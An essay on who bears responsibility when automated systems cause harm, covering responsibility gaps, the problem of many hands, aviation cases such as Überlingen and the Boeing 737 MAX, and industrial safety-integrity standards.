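Signing can certainly create a duty to pay or explain, but it is much less clear that it can create blame. Someone who signs a statement accepting blame for the weather does not become guilty when a storm sinks a ship. A company might also pay a junior officer to sign. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for a machine's outputs without having created them or understood them well enough to prevent harm. The person nearest the controls is at particular risk of becoming one.

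A more modest version avoids much of this difficulty. The signer accepts only the duty to answer for the machine, and could do so even after the harm. Either way, the acceptance means little unless the signer understands the machine's limits and is free to refuse it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account of human control similarly requires that, for every relevant action of a system, at least one person in its design or use knows what the system can and cannot do, understands their own responsibility for it, and is able to meet it.

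### Doubts about whether a gap exists or matters

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create a gap in responsibility. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can extend to new kinds of machine. After a death in the pump room, the family would demand an explanation, investigators would question the maker, and the owner might apologise and change the door. People would still hold one another responsible, whether or not anyone had foreseen that the door would close.

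Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is also more optimistic than Matthias. According to Champagne's reply, *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Königs accepts that autonomous machines produce gaps but holds that these need not be a problem. There is a good case for this, because after a fatal accident people mostly want compensation for the family, an explanation and a safer machine. Insurance, an investigation and a redesign can provide these even if nobody is to blame. Ryan and colleagues report that some philosophers even welcome gaps because they spare individuals unfair blame and hard decisions. The York group rejects leaving responsibility unclear, partly because doing so exposes people to unfair blame.

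Champagne argues that Königs's position is incoherent. In his view, the term "responsibility gap" implies that something that ought to be there is missing, so nobody can consistently accept that a gap exists and be indifferent to it. He may be right about the term, but Königs could drop the word "gap" and still ask what anyone loses when nobody is to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identify four kinds of responsibility gap. One, the culpability gap, arises when nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrong, such as an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. They worry that designers and operators who can always excuse themselves will take less care, and that angry people will look for a scapegoat.

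A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their actions to one another. One example is a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis and cannot explain it to the patient. A captain who cannot tell a family why the door closed is in the same position. A public accountability gap is similar but concerns public bodies. It can arise when an agency buys software from a private company that will not disclose how the software works.

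An active responsibility gap exists before any harm is done, when the people who design, sell or use a machine do not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. For example, a manager may sincerely believe that customers benefit from a product and that its harmful effects are somebody else's concern.

These distinctions weaken the case for indifference. Insurance can pay the technician's family and still leave them without an explanation, and a rich company may find it cheaper to pay than to improve the door. A more explainable controller would help the captain, but explaining the closing afterwards doesn't mean anyone could have predicted it. However, Matthias described only the culpability gap. The other three can arise even when somebody is clearly to blame, so people can do a great deal about them without settling his argument.

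Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, also defend the idea that an accident can be nobody's fault. They note that bridges occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and that society accepts this. They would accept it for AI as well if its makers keep failures as rare as is technologically feasible and minimise the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what reasonable care means for AI. They also object to letting engineers decide this, since engineers may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree.

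At present, there are good grounds for the claim that nobody is to blame. Ryan and colleagues cite a catalogue of more than 400 AI standards but find little agreement on what good practice is for safety-critical machine learning. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to judge whether a shipowner was careful. But engineers had to develop standards for bridges too, and as standards for learned controllers become established, fewer accidents should be this hard to judge.

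### The problem of many hands

Kiener (2025) argues that many people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes, which is the opposite of a responsibility gap. This can make it just as hard to decide whom to hold to account. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty among public officials in 1980 as "the problem of many hands", and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in 1996. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Some of them may escape blame they deserve while others take too much.

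In another version of the pump room case, the interlock is the original one and the alarm works. The technician needs 20 seconds to get out, and the designers allowed 30. The maker has since fitted a faster door that shuts four seconds earlier. The installer put the alarm behind a noisy pump, so the technician takes four seconds to notice it. The crew have stored paint in the passage, and climbing over it takes another four. This leaves the technician 18 seconds, two fewer than needed, and the technician dies.

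Each party can truthfully say that its lapse alone would have left 26 seconds, more than enough for the technician to escape. That excuse is weak, because designers allow spare time so that people can survive a few mistakes, and each party used four of the ten spare seconds without checking whether anyone else was relying on them. If any one of them had done its job, the technician would have escaped with two seconds to spare.

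The Idaho accident had the same structure, with lapses by several parties over 27 years. Bovens describes the conduct of large organisations as a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because people often leave before anyone discovers the effects of the rules they made.

The case is harder when no single person's contribution makes a difference. Suppose forty people each left a small item in the passage, and each item delayed the technician by 0.3 seconds. The total delay is still 12 seconds, but removing any one item would have left the technician with 18.3 seconds, which is too few. Ryan and colleagues found something similar in a tool that predicts complications of diabetes from patient records. About 15% of poorer patients' data was missing, compared with about 5% for others, so the tool could be less accurate for poorer patients. No single clinician's missing entry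 mattered much. The clinicians were also keeping ordinary medical records, and nobody had given them the job of collecting data to train an AI system.

One way to distinguish many hands from a true responsibility gap is to imagine a complete record of what everyone did and knew. In the case of the early door, the badly placed alarm and the paint, the record would show three lapses and who made them. People might still argue about how to divide the blame, or find it odd that three minor lapses add up to a death, but there would be somebody to blame. In a true gap, the record would show that everyone had acted properly, but blame would still seem called for. The careful shipowner's accident is the nearest case so far, but many people would call it bad luck.

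Real investigators never have a complete record, so they may be unable to tell the two problems apart. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". "Epistemic" means related to knowledge, and missing knowledge is the part of the problem that better records can help with.

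Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation itself to account, which avoids identifying individuals. It can hold the person at the top to account for everyone below. It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which is quick but unfair to people such as a cook on the ship with the blocked passage. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers the last the most morally adequate, but it requires the most evidence about who did what.

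### The York method

Thompson's remedy was to design responsibility into organisations beforehand, for example by creating oversight bodies and giving conflicting duties to different people. The York group has turned a similar idea into a diagram that engineers can draw before a machine enters service. Each entry records that an actor (a person, an institution or an AI system) is responsible, in a stated sense, for an occurrence (a decision, an action or an omission). The diagram also shows resources, such as a warning or training data, and who uses them.

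In the 2023 paper's method, a team that includes engineers, lawyers and people who know the work lists everyone involved in running the machine, along with their tasks and legal duties. The team then works back to the people who developed the machine. After drawing a diagram of who is responsible for what, it goes through each task with seven prompts: insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated, missing, early or late, and incorrect. Chemical engineers have long used similar prompts to find hazards in a plant.

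For the pump room with the learned controller, part of the result might look like this:

| Actor | Task | Prompt | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Train the controller | Insufficient | Too few recordings with steam in the room |
| Controller | Close the door in a flood | Early | The door closes on someone inside |
| Chief engineer | Test the alarm and camera weekly | Overloaded | Tests lapse when the ship is short of staff |
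| Installer and chief engineer | Set the warning time | Duplicated | Each assumes that the other has done it |
| Nobody | Retest the controller when the room changes | Missing | A new lamp dazzles the camera |

The last row is probably the most useful, because the team would not have found it in any existing job description. The team could give the retesting to the maker, which has the test recordings, and require the owner to report every change to the room. It could also make the installer alone responsible for the warning time. In the diabetes example, the York group similarly added the task of compensating for the missing data and gave it to the AI developer, who had the skills to do it.

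After an accident, the team redraws the diagram and changes the type of responsibility wherever something went wrong. Suppose steam sets off the controller and the door closes on a technician. The controller becomes only causally responsible for the early closing, because in this method an AI system cannot be answerable. The maker, whose role was to train the controller, becomes answerable for training it on too few recordings with steam. The maker may have a good answer, for example that it collected all the recordings it reasonably could and warned the owner about what was missing. If the chief engineer did every test on time, the engineer's entry does not change.

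Ryan and colleagues applied the method to the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, and lost track of her path each time. The diagram they analysed connects the car's late warning to Uber's poor risk assessment, and shows that the company failed to monitor whether the safety driver was paying attention. But the public reports named nobody inside Uber, so the company appears as a single actor. The method cannot distinguish between the people within an organisation unless someone has recorded what they did.

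The diagrams are meant to form part of a safety case, the documented argument that a machine is acceptably safe for a particular use. A court may use the same document to decide what duties each party had and whether it carried them out. This gives the parties a reason to agree on the entries carefully, but it may also tempt them to keep their own entries short.

The method is still largely untested. The white paper reports encouraging comments from experts but no formal study with industrial safety engineers and no trial on a real safety case. The method has no settled criteria for deciding when a contribution makes someone answerable rather than merely being a cause. It also can't prove that a shortage of training data caused a particular error, because the trained model is too opaque. The white paper excludes general-purpose AI models used as the main decision-maker, so it doesn't yet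 cover an AI agent that chooses its own sequence of actions.

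## Control and the time to intervene: autopilots and collision avoidance

Whether the person on duty deserves the blame for an accident or is only a "liability sink" often depends on how many seconds they had to intervene. Aviation is a good field for studying this, because pilots share control with machines on nearly every commercial flight, and flight recorders usually let investigators work out what the pilots and the machines did, and when.

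### What a person needs in order to intervene

A person has a meaningful opportunity to intervene only if

time available > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act

The time available starts when the person could first notice a problem and ends at the last moment when they could still avoid the harm. Suppose a valve starts to close by mistake, an alarm sounds five seconds later, and the plant will be damaged unless the valve is open again within 25 seconds of starting to close. The person on duty has 20 seconds. If reopening the valve takes eight seconds, they have 12 to notice the alarm, work out what it means and choose what to do.

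A designer needs to compare those 12 seconds with the time a slow response takes at night in difficult conditions, with other alarms sounding. The average response time is the wrong figure to use because, if half of all operators need longer than 12 seconds, half of the interventions will come too late.

The person also needs information that reveals the fault, the authority to overrule the machine, and a working override. The Idaho gas system had no such override, so even an alert operator could only have fled. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, grid staff were switching some voltage-control equipment by hand, which was too slow for the final rise in voltage. A court may later ask whether a supervisor took reasonable care, but failing to intervene is not neglect if the supervisor had no chance to do so.

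### How monitoring weakens the person who monitors

In "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they cannot think how to automate. These are usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

Monitoring an automatic system and taking over from it are both harder than they look. Manual skill fades without practice, so someone who has watched a machine for years may be clumsy when they finally have to take over. They also need more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. And they first have to find out the present state of the process, which someone who had been controlling it would already know. Monitoring is hard because people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot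 keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

Bored operators take longer to notice a problem, operators who lack context take longer to diagnose it, and operators who are out of practice take longer to act. After a machine has worked well for ten years, its operators may therefore be too slow to intervene in time, even though nobody has changed the machine.

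Simulator training helps with skill, but instructors can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) suggests shifting tasks between person and machine as the situation changes, instead of fixing the division once. Progress has been slow, and a later tribute to Bainbridge's paper, also called *Ironies of Automation*, lists accidents since 1983 that involved the problems she described.

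### The pilot in command

Aviation law puts one person, the pilot in command, in charge of an aircraft. The American rule, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes that pilot directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and gives them final authority over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the other operating rules as far as the emergency requires. AOPA, an American pilots' association, compares this power to that of ships' captains in the days of sail.

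The rule sensibly gives authority and responsibility to the same person, but it cannot ensure that the person has the time or information to act on them. It applies equally whether the pilot has been flying by hand or watching an autopilot for six hours.

Collision-avoidance equipment complicates the pilot's authority. The usual system is TCAS, which international rules call ACAS. A computer in each aircraft uses radio signals to track others nearby. It first gives a traffic advisory, a warning to look out and prepare. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The computers in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS has sensors and decision logic, but the standard version has no actuator, so the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre and should begin it within five seconds.

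According to *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, guidance from the British aviation regulator, the UK CAA, a crew that ignores the instruction loses its own protection and also restricts the choices available to the other aircraft's system. The decision therefore affects the people in the other aircraft, whose captain has no say in it.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona hit a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both Boeing pilots died. The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigation agency.

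The aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich, employed by the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide, was responsible for both. He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians were changing the radar system that night, and he didn't know that this had removed the visual warning of impending conflicts. They had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through. The Zurich controller was also moving between two workstations, trying to guide a late Airbus towards another airport.

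| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews get a TCAS traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev crew start to descend. At the same moment, TCAS instructs them to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing captain switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb, and the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
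| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

Both crews had enough time to respond, with 36 seconds to follow an instruction that takes five seconds to begin carrying out. The Boeing captain reacted in about two seconds, although his copilot was in the lavatory. The Tupolev crew also reacted promptly, but they followed the controller, who then told them that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left.

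Either safeguard would probably have worked by itself. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS would have separated the aircraft if the Tupolev crew had climbed. But the controller did not know what TCAS had instructed, because the equipment sent him no signal, and TCAS did not take his instruction into account.

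The four documents that instructed the crew did not settle whether to obey TCAS or the controller, and even a crew who had read them all would have had trouble reconciling them in half a minute. A technical annex from ICAO, the UN aviation agency, warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS advisory, but ICAO's operating procedures let pilots use their best judgement. The TCAS maker's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow its advisories. The Tupolev's flight manual described following the controller's instructions correctly as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision.

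The TCAS software also had a weakness. It could reverse an instruction if a crew did the opposite, and a reversal might have sent the Boeing up while the Tupolev went down. Eurocontrol's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014), a briefing from the European air traffic organisation, explains that the version then in use would not reverse while the converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, and names this limit as a contributory factor at Überlingen. BFU noted that the conditions for a reversal were not met but did not list the software's design among the causes.

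### How the rules changed

Two airliners had already nearly collided over Japan on 31 January 2001, after one pilot followed the controller's clearance to descend and ignored an advisory to climb. The aircraft came within about 10 metres of each other, according to FlightGlobal, and avoided a collision only because the pilots could see what was happening. The violent manoeuvres injured passengers and crew. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) dates the Japanese investigation report to 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision over Überlingen.

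ICAO amended its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* in 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, unless compliance would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground also take precedence over the advisory.

The amended text still preserves the pilot's "best judgement and full authority". BFU had objected to this because the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". That is usually true of the other aircraft's movements, especially at night, but a pilot may know something else that TCAS does not, such as that an engine has failed. The text is probably best read as letting pilots disobey TCAS only when they have a reason of that kind. Under an American advisory circular of 2001, which BFU quotes, a crew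 who do not respond effectively take responsibility for the safety of the flight.

The controller's position is clearer. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British copy of a European rule, a controller stops being responsible for separating the affected aircraft once a pilot reports an advisory or departs from a clearance in order to follow one. The controller becomes responsible again when he or she acknowledges that the crew have resumed the clearance, or that they are resuming it and have a new one. Few rules on automation specify so precisely when responsibility changes hands. A similar provision existed in 2002, but it could not help a controller who had not heard the pilot's report. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft transmit advisories to controllers automatically.

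EASA, the European aviation regulator, has warned that pilots still sometimes misread their manuals as allowing them to disregard an advisory when they think they can see the other aircraft.

### The Skyguide convictions

On 4 September 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others (Swissinfo, *Four Skyguide employees found guilty*, 2007). Three managers received suspended one-year prison sentences. News outlets disagreed about the sentence of the fourth convicted employee, who had been in charge of the maintenance work. Swissinfo reported a fine of 13,500 francs, DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) added 90 days in jail, and The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* put the fine at 150 francs. Since 90 times 150 is 13,500, the court probably imposed 90 daily units of 150 francs, a common form of fine in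 Switzerland.

The managers had blamed the controllers' unprofessional conduct. The judge replied that none of the managers could excuse themselves by saying that somebody else might have prevented the disaster. The court was right to reject this excuse, which the maker, installer and crew could each have offered in the pump room with the early door. The managers had months or years to put a second controller on duty, while the man at the screen had less than a minute to act.

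The court acquitted the controller who had been resting, according to The Independent. It never tried the controller on duty, because a Russian father who had lost his family in the collision had stabbed him to death.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crew at Überlingen acted against a correct instruction from their collision avoidance system, whereas the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had to override an automatic system that was responding to false sensor data. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

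The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

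Relying on one sensor was a strange choice. If MCAS failed to act when needed, the aircraft would handle slightly worse in a manoeuvre that airline pilots rarely fly, but if it acted needlessly near the ground, everyone aboard could die. When the harm from needless action (C) is so much larger than the harm from failing to act (L), the machine should act only on very strong evidence. Boeing should therefore have required both sensors to agree, as it did after the accidents.

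Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise any MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency, and to cut power to the stabiliser motor with two switches. It therefore left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A typical runaway is continuous, but MCAS ran for up to ten seconds, stopped when a pilot corrected it, and started again five seconds later. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and misleading speed and height alerts. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced these alerts.

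Boeing's safety assessment used a standard assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, so a response in four seconds would have stopped the movement after 1.1 degrees. After ten seconds, the stabiliser would have moved the full 2.5 degrees. In 2020 a US House committee reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

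Crews could sometimes save the aircraft. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, faced the same fault on the same plane. They used the switches after several minutes and landed safely. The next day's captain brought the nose back up more than twenty times without using the switches, then handed over to the first officer, who could not keep it up.

The Ethiopian crew had more information, because after the first crash Boeing and the US aviation regulator had reminded pilots of the procedure for overriding MCAS. They cut power to the trim motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel meant to replace it. They had left the engines at take-off thrust, which made this worse. When they restored power to the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

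The legal consequences fell mainly on Boeing. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the regulator about MCAS. Most of that went to airlines, and $500 million went to the victims' families. The only individual whom US prosecutors charged, a former chief technical pilot, was acquitted in 2022. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and a judge rejected a plea deal. In 2025 prosecutors settled with Boeing again, for more than $1.1 billion, and asked the judge to drop the case. Wicho (2025) reported in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that the judge did so that November but made clear that he disagreed.

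Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so juries in the continuing civil cases decide only the compensation. One jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. An appeals court overturned an order that let investors sue as a group over Boeing's safety disclosures, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*. The criminal charge concerned what Boeing told the regulator, so no criminal court has decided whether it was reckless to rely on a crew to react within four seconds.

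### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing people and objects into the ceiling. A second, smaller drop followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report of 2011.

Three units on the A330 supplied data on the angle of the wing to the air, and the flight computers compared their values. One unit began producing brief false spikes. The software was meant to ignore a spike by using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, but if another spike was present when that interval ended, the software could accept the false value. The flight computers then responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down. The Bureau knew of no other such event in 28 million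 flight hours on aircraft of this type.

The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond immediately. It soon recovered, and the crew landed at a remote airfield in Western Australia. Their intervention mattered for the rest of the flight, but it could not have prevented the injuries, because people not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling within a second or two. When harm happens that fast, the person at the controls cannot prevent it, and the responsibility falls on whoever designed and tested the software.

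The Qantas passengers were much luckier than those on the MAX. The Airbus fault occurred only after an unusual sequence of data spikes, the false commands were brief, and the aircraft was high enough to lose a few hundred feet safely. A single bad sensor could trigger MCAS, which kept acting close to the ground.

### An automatic landing in Colorado

On 20 December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system flew and landed an aircraft near Denver with two pilots on board. Garmin said this was the system's first use in a real emergency (Good Morning America, 2025). Autoland is meant for emergencies in which the pilot can no longer fly. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands the aircraft and stops it.

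The aircraft, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air operated by Buffalo River Aviation, lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. According to the operator, quoted in Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025), an emergency descent mode started automatically, and the pilots then let Autoland take over. The aircraft landed safely a little over 30 minutes after leaving Aspen.

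It is not obvious who was in command. Early coverage, such as Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology*, reported that the pilot was incapacitated. The operator denied this and, in a statement that appears in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, attributed the reports entirely to the system's automated messages. It told King Air Magazine that the pilots had used their emergency command authority to leave the system engaged and were ready to take back control if it malfunctioned.

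By the operator's account, the pilots were in command throughout and delegated the flying to Autoland. They had plenty of time to intervene, but loss of pressure can impair a pilot's judgement before the pilot notices, which gave them a reason to leave Autoland on. The operator has an interest in showing that its crew were capable, but its account fits the known facts, including the aircraft's return home the next day. The automated messages are weaker evidence about the crew, because they could show that Autoland was active but not whether the pilots were unconscious or had chosen to leave it on.

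The problem would be harder if the pilot really had lost consciousness. American regulations define the pilot in command as a person, so Autoland could not fill that role. The pilot would remain pilot in command but be unable to act, and the landing would depend on decisions that Garmin's engineers made years earlier.

### Whether blame settles on the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often misplace blame for accidents in automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her view, a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a crash, even with little control over it, and so protect the technology's reputation.

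One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indication of the water level in the reactor. The operators believed there was too much water, so they switched off pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers reported human error, but plant managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had chosen to keep the plant running.

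Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The crew had more than four minutes, which was enough time to recover. But the stall warning stopped when the wings' angle to the airflow became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. French investigators listed several causes, including training and the way the aircraft presented information, while American headlines focused on the pilots.

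Elish also attributes this pattern partly to certification, which treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a handover fails, the equipment has still met its standard, so the pilot appears to be the only one at fault. The 737 MAX is a good example. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive said that crews had not completely followed the procedures in some cases, but those procedures relied on optimistic assumptions about how fast pilots react.

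Her evidence is a small number of famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that blame can fall this way but not how often it does. She accepts that it does not always. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and its maker was blamed. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the story became public only after months of inquiry. The Skyguide verdict, which came five years after the collision, is another exception. Misplaced blame seems most likely in the first weeks, when the operator's actions are easy to describe and the designer's decisions are not yet public.

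Defenders of the pilot-in-command rule can reply that somebody has to decide, and that sharing command is dangerous. Flight 447 supports them, because two pilots moved their controls in opposite directions and neither could feel what the other was doing. On the Tupolev, the operator's documents named one pilot as commander and the ministry's named another, though BFU concluded that the instructor was in command. A person who can improvise is also valuable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in human performance, which engineers tend to see as a liability, is an indispensable asset. Over Japan, the pilots avoided a collision by changing what they were doing once they saw each other.

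This is a good argument for a clear order of priority, but the order need not always put a person's judgement first. The instructor on the Tupolev made a single, clear decision, and it was wrong. ICAO responded by ranking the collision-avoidance system's advisory above the controller's instructions and narrowing the captain's reasons for refusing it.

A captain can have final authority in the cockpit without bearing all the blame for an accident. Managers, manufacturers and regulators can still be responsible for how much time, information and control the captain had. The Swiss court judged the managers on this basis without changing who had authority in the air.

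The safety driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 is a harder case. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Uber's software had disabled the car's own emergency braking. The software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that hard braking was necessary, but it was not designed to alert her. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone instead of the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors never charged Uber. She had an opportunity to intervene and deserves some blame for missing it. But Uber had given her the kind of long, dull monitoring job that Bainbridge had warned about 35 years earlier, and had disabled the automatic brakes that might have made up for her inattention.

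## Duties assigned before the event: industrial interlocks and reactor shutdown systems

Uber made its decisions about the brakes and the safety driver long before the crash in Tempe. Process plants and nuclear power stations depend on similar decisions, but their rules require the company to settle in advance who makes each one, who checks it and how it is recorded. The company assigns these duties for each safety function, meaning one complete protective task, such as closing the fuel valve when a furnace gets too hot.

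### The safety lifecycle

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508, first published between 1998 and 2000, covers electronic safety systems in any industry. IEC 61511, first published in 2003, applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries, and mainly concerns the companies that design and run those plants. Regulators such as Britain's HSE use both standards as a benchmark of good practice, though neither is law.

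Both standards cover a safety function from the first analysis of the plant to the function's removal. At each stage the company must identify the people or departments responsible, tell them their duties and make sure they are competent.

| Stage | Main duty | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Work out what could go wrong, how often and how badly | Risk assessment |
| Required reliability | Decide how much of the risk the function must remove | Reliability target |
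| Specification | State the set point, response time, safe state, reset and bypass arrangements | Safety requirements specification |
| Design and installation | Build to the specification and check the result on site | Calculations and validation report |
| Operation | Test at the stated interval, repair faults, log every trip | Test records and bypass log |
| Change | Analyse the effects before altering anything | Approved change request |
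| Removal | Check that nothing still depends on the function | Authorisation to remove |

Before a plant takes in any hazardous material, a team has to assess whether the earlier stages were done properly. IEC 61511 requires this team to include at least one senior person from outside the design team. IEC 61508 requires more independence as the potential consequences become more severe, up to assessment by a separate organisation.

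The operating organisation must also compare the function's behaviour with what the designers assumed. If the designers expected one real demand in ten years and the function acts three times in its first year, the hazard analysis was probably wrong and someone has to redo it. IEC 61511 therefore has companies track the causes of both real and false trips.

### Reliability bands

The standards define four levels of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that is needed no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed.

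| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously about once every ten years, and the company will tolerate a rupture no more than once in 1,000 years. The safety function may then fail on at most one demand in 100, a failure probability of 0.01.

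The designer next has to show that the equipment can achieve this. Some failures reveal themselves at once, but a valve that has stuck open may look healthy until a test or an emergency. Let λ be the rate of these undetected dangerous failures per hour, and suppose that a test every T hours finds and repairs them all. Just after a test, the probability that the function has failed is zero. After t hours it is about λt, as long as that number is small. It rises steadily to λT and returns to zero at the next test, so the average is half the peak:

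average failure probability ≈ λT / 2

With two such failures per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), this gives

2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.009

The function just reaches SIL 2, and whether it stays there depends as much on the operating organisation as on the maker. If a manager extends the test interval from one year to two, the average probability of failure on demand doubles to about 0.018, which is only SIL 1, even though the equipment is unchanged. Poor tests have a similar effect. If the yearly test misses a fifth of the hidden failures, and those failures remain until technicians replace the equipment after ten years, the average is about 0.025.

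The formula covers only random hardware failures, such as those caused by wear. A mistake in the software or the specification is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. IEC 61508 prescribes design methods, reviews and tests to guard against such mistakes, and these become stricter at higher levels. It doesn't try to calculate the probability of the mistakes.

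### Authorising a bypass

Under the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, a plant may keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that substitute measures give enough protection. Someone must authorise the bypass, and the company decides who may do so. Control room operators must be able to see that the bypass is active, staff must log it, and the procedures must state how long it may last.

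Suppose the pressure sensor on the vessel fails on a Monday and a new one will take four days to arrive. A technician asks for a bypass. An engineer who knows the hazard analysis proposes that an operator watch a second gauge and close the valve by hand at a stated pressure. A manager approves this until noon on Friday. The log records the device, the reason, the substitute, the expiry time and the three names, and each new shift reads and signs it. On Friday the technician fits the new sensor, removes the bypass and tests the safety function. If the sensor is late, the approval expires and the plant shuts down unless the manager approves the bypass again.

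A four-day bypass lasts about 1.1% of a year. Without any substitute, the function would fail on every demand during that time, and its average failure probability over the year would rise from 0.009 to about 0.02. If an operator watches the gauge instead and fails about one time in ten, as HSE assumes, the yearly average is just under 0.01 and the function remains in SIL 2. But if the bypass stays in place all year with the operator as the substitute, the average is 0.1, which doesn't qualify even for SIL 1.

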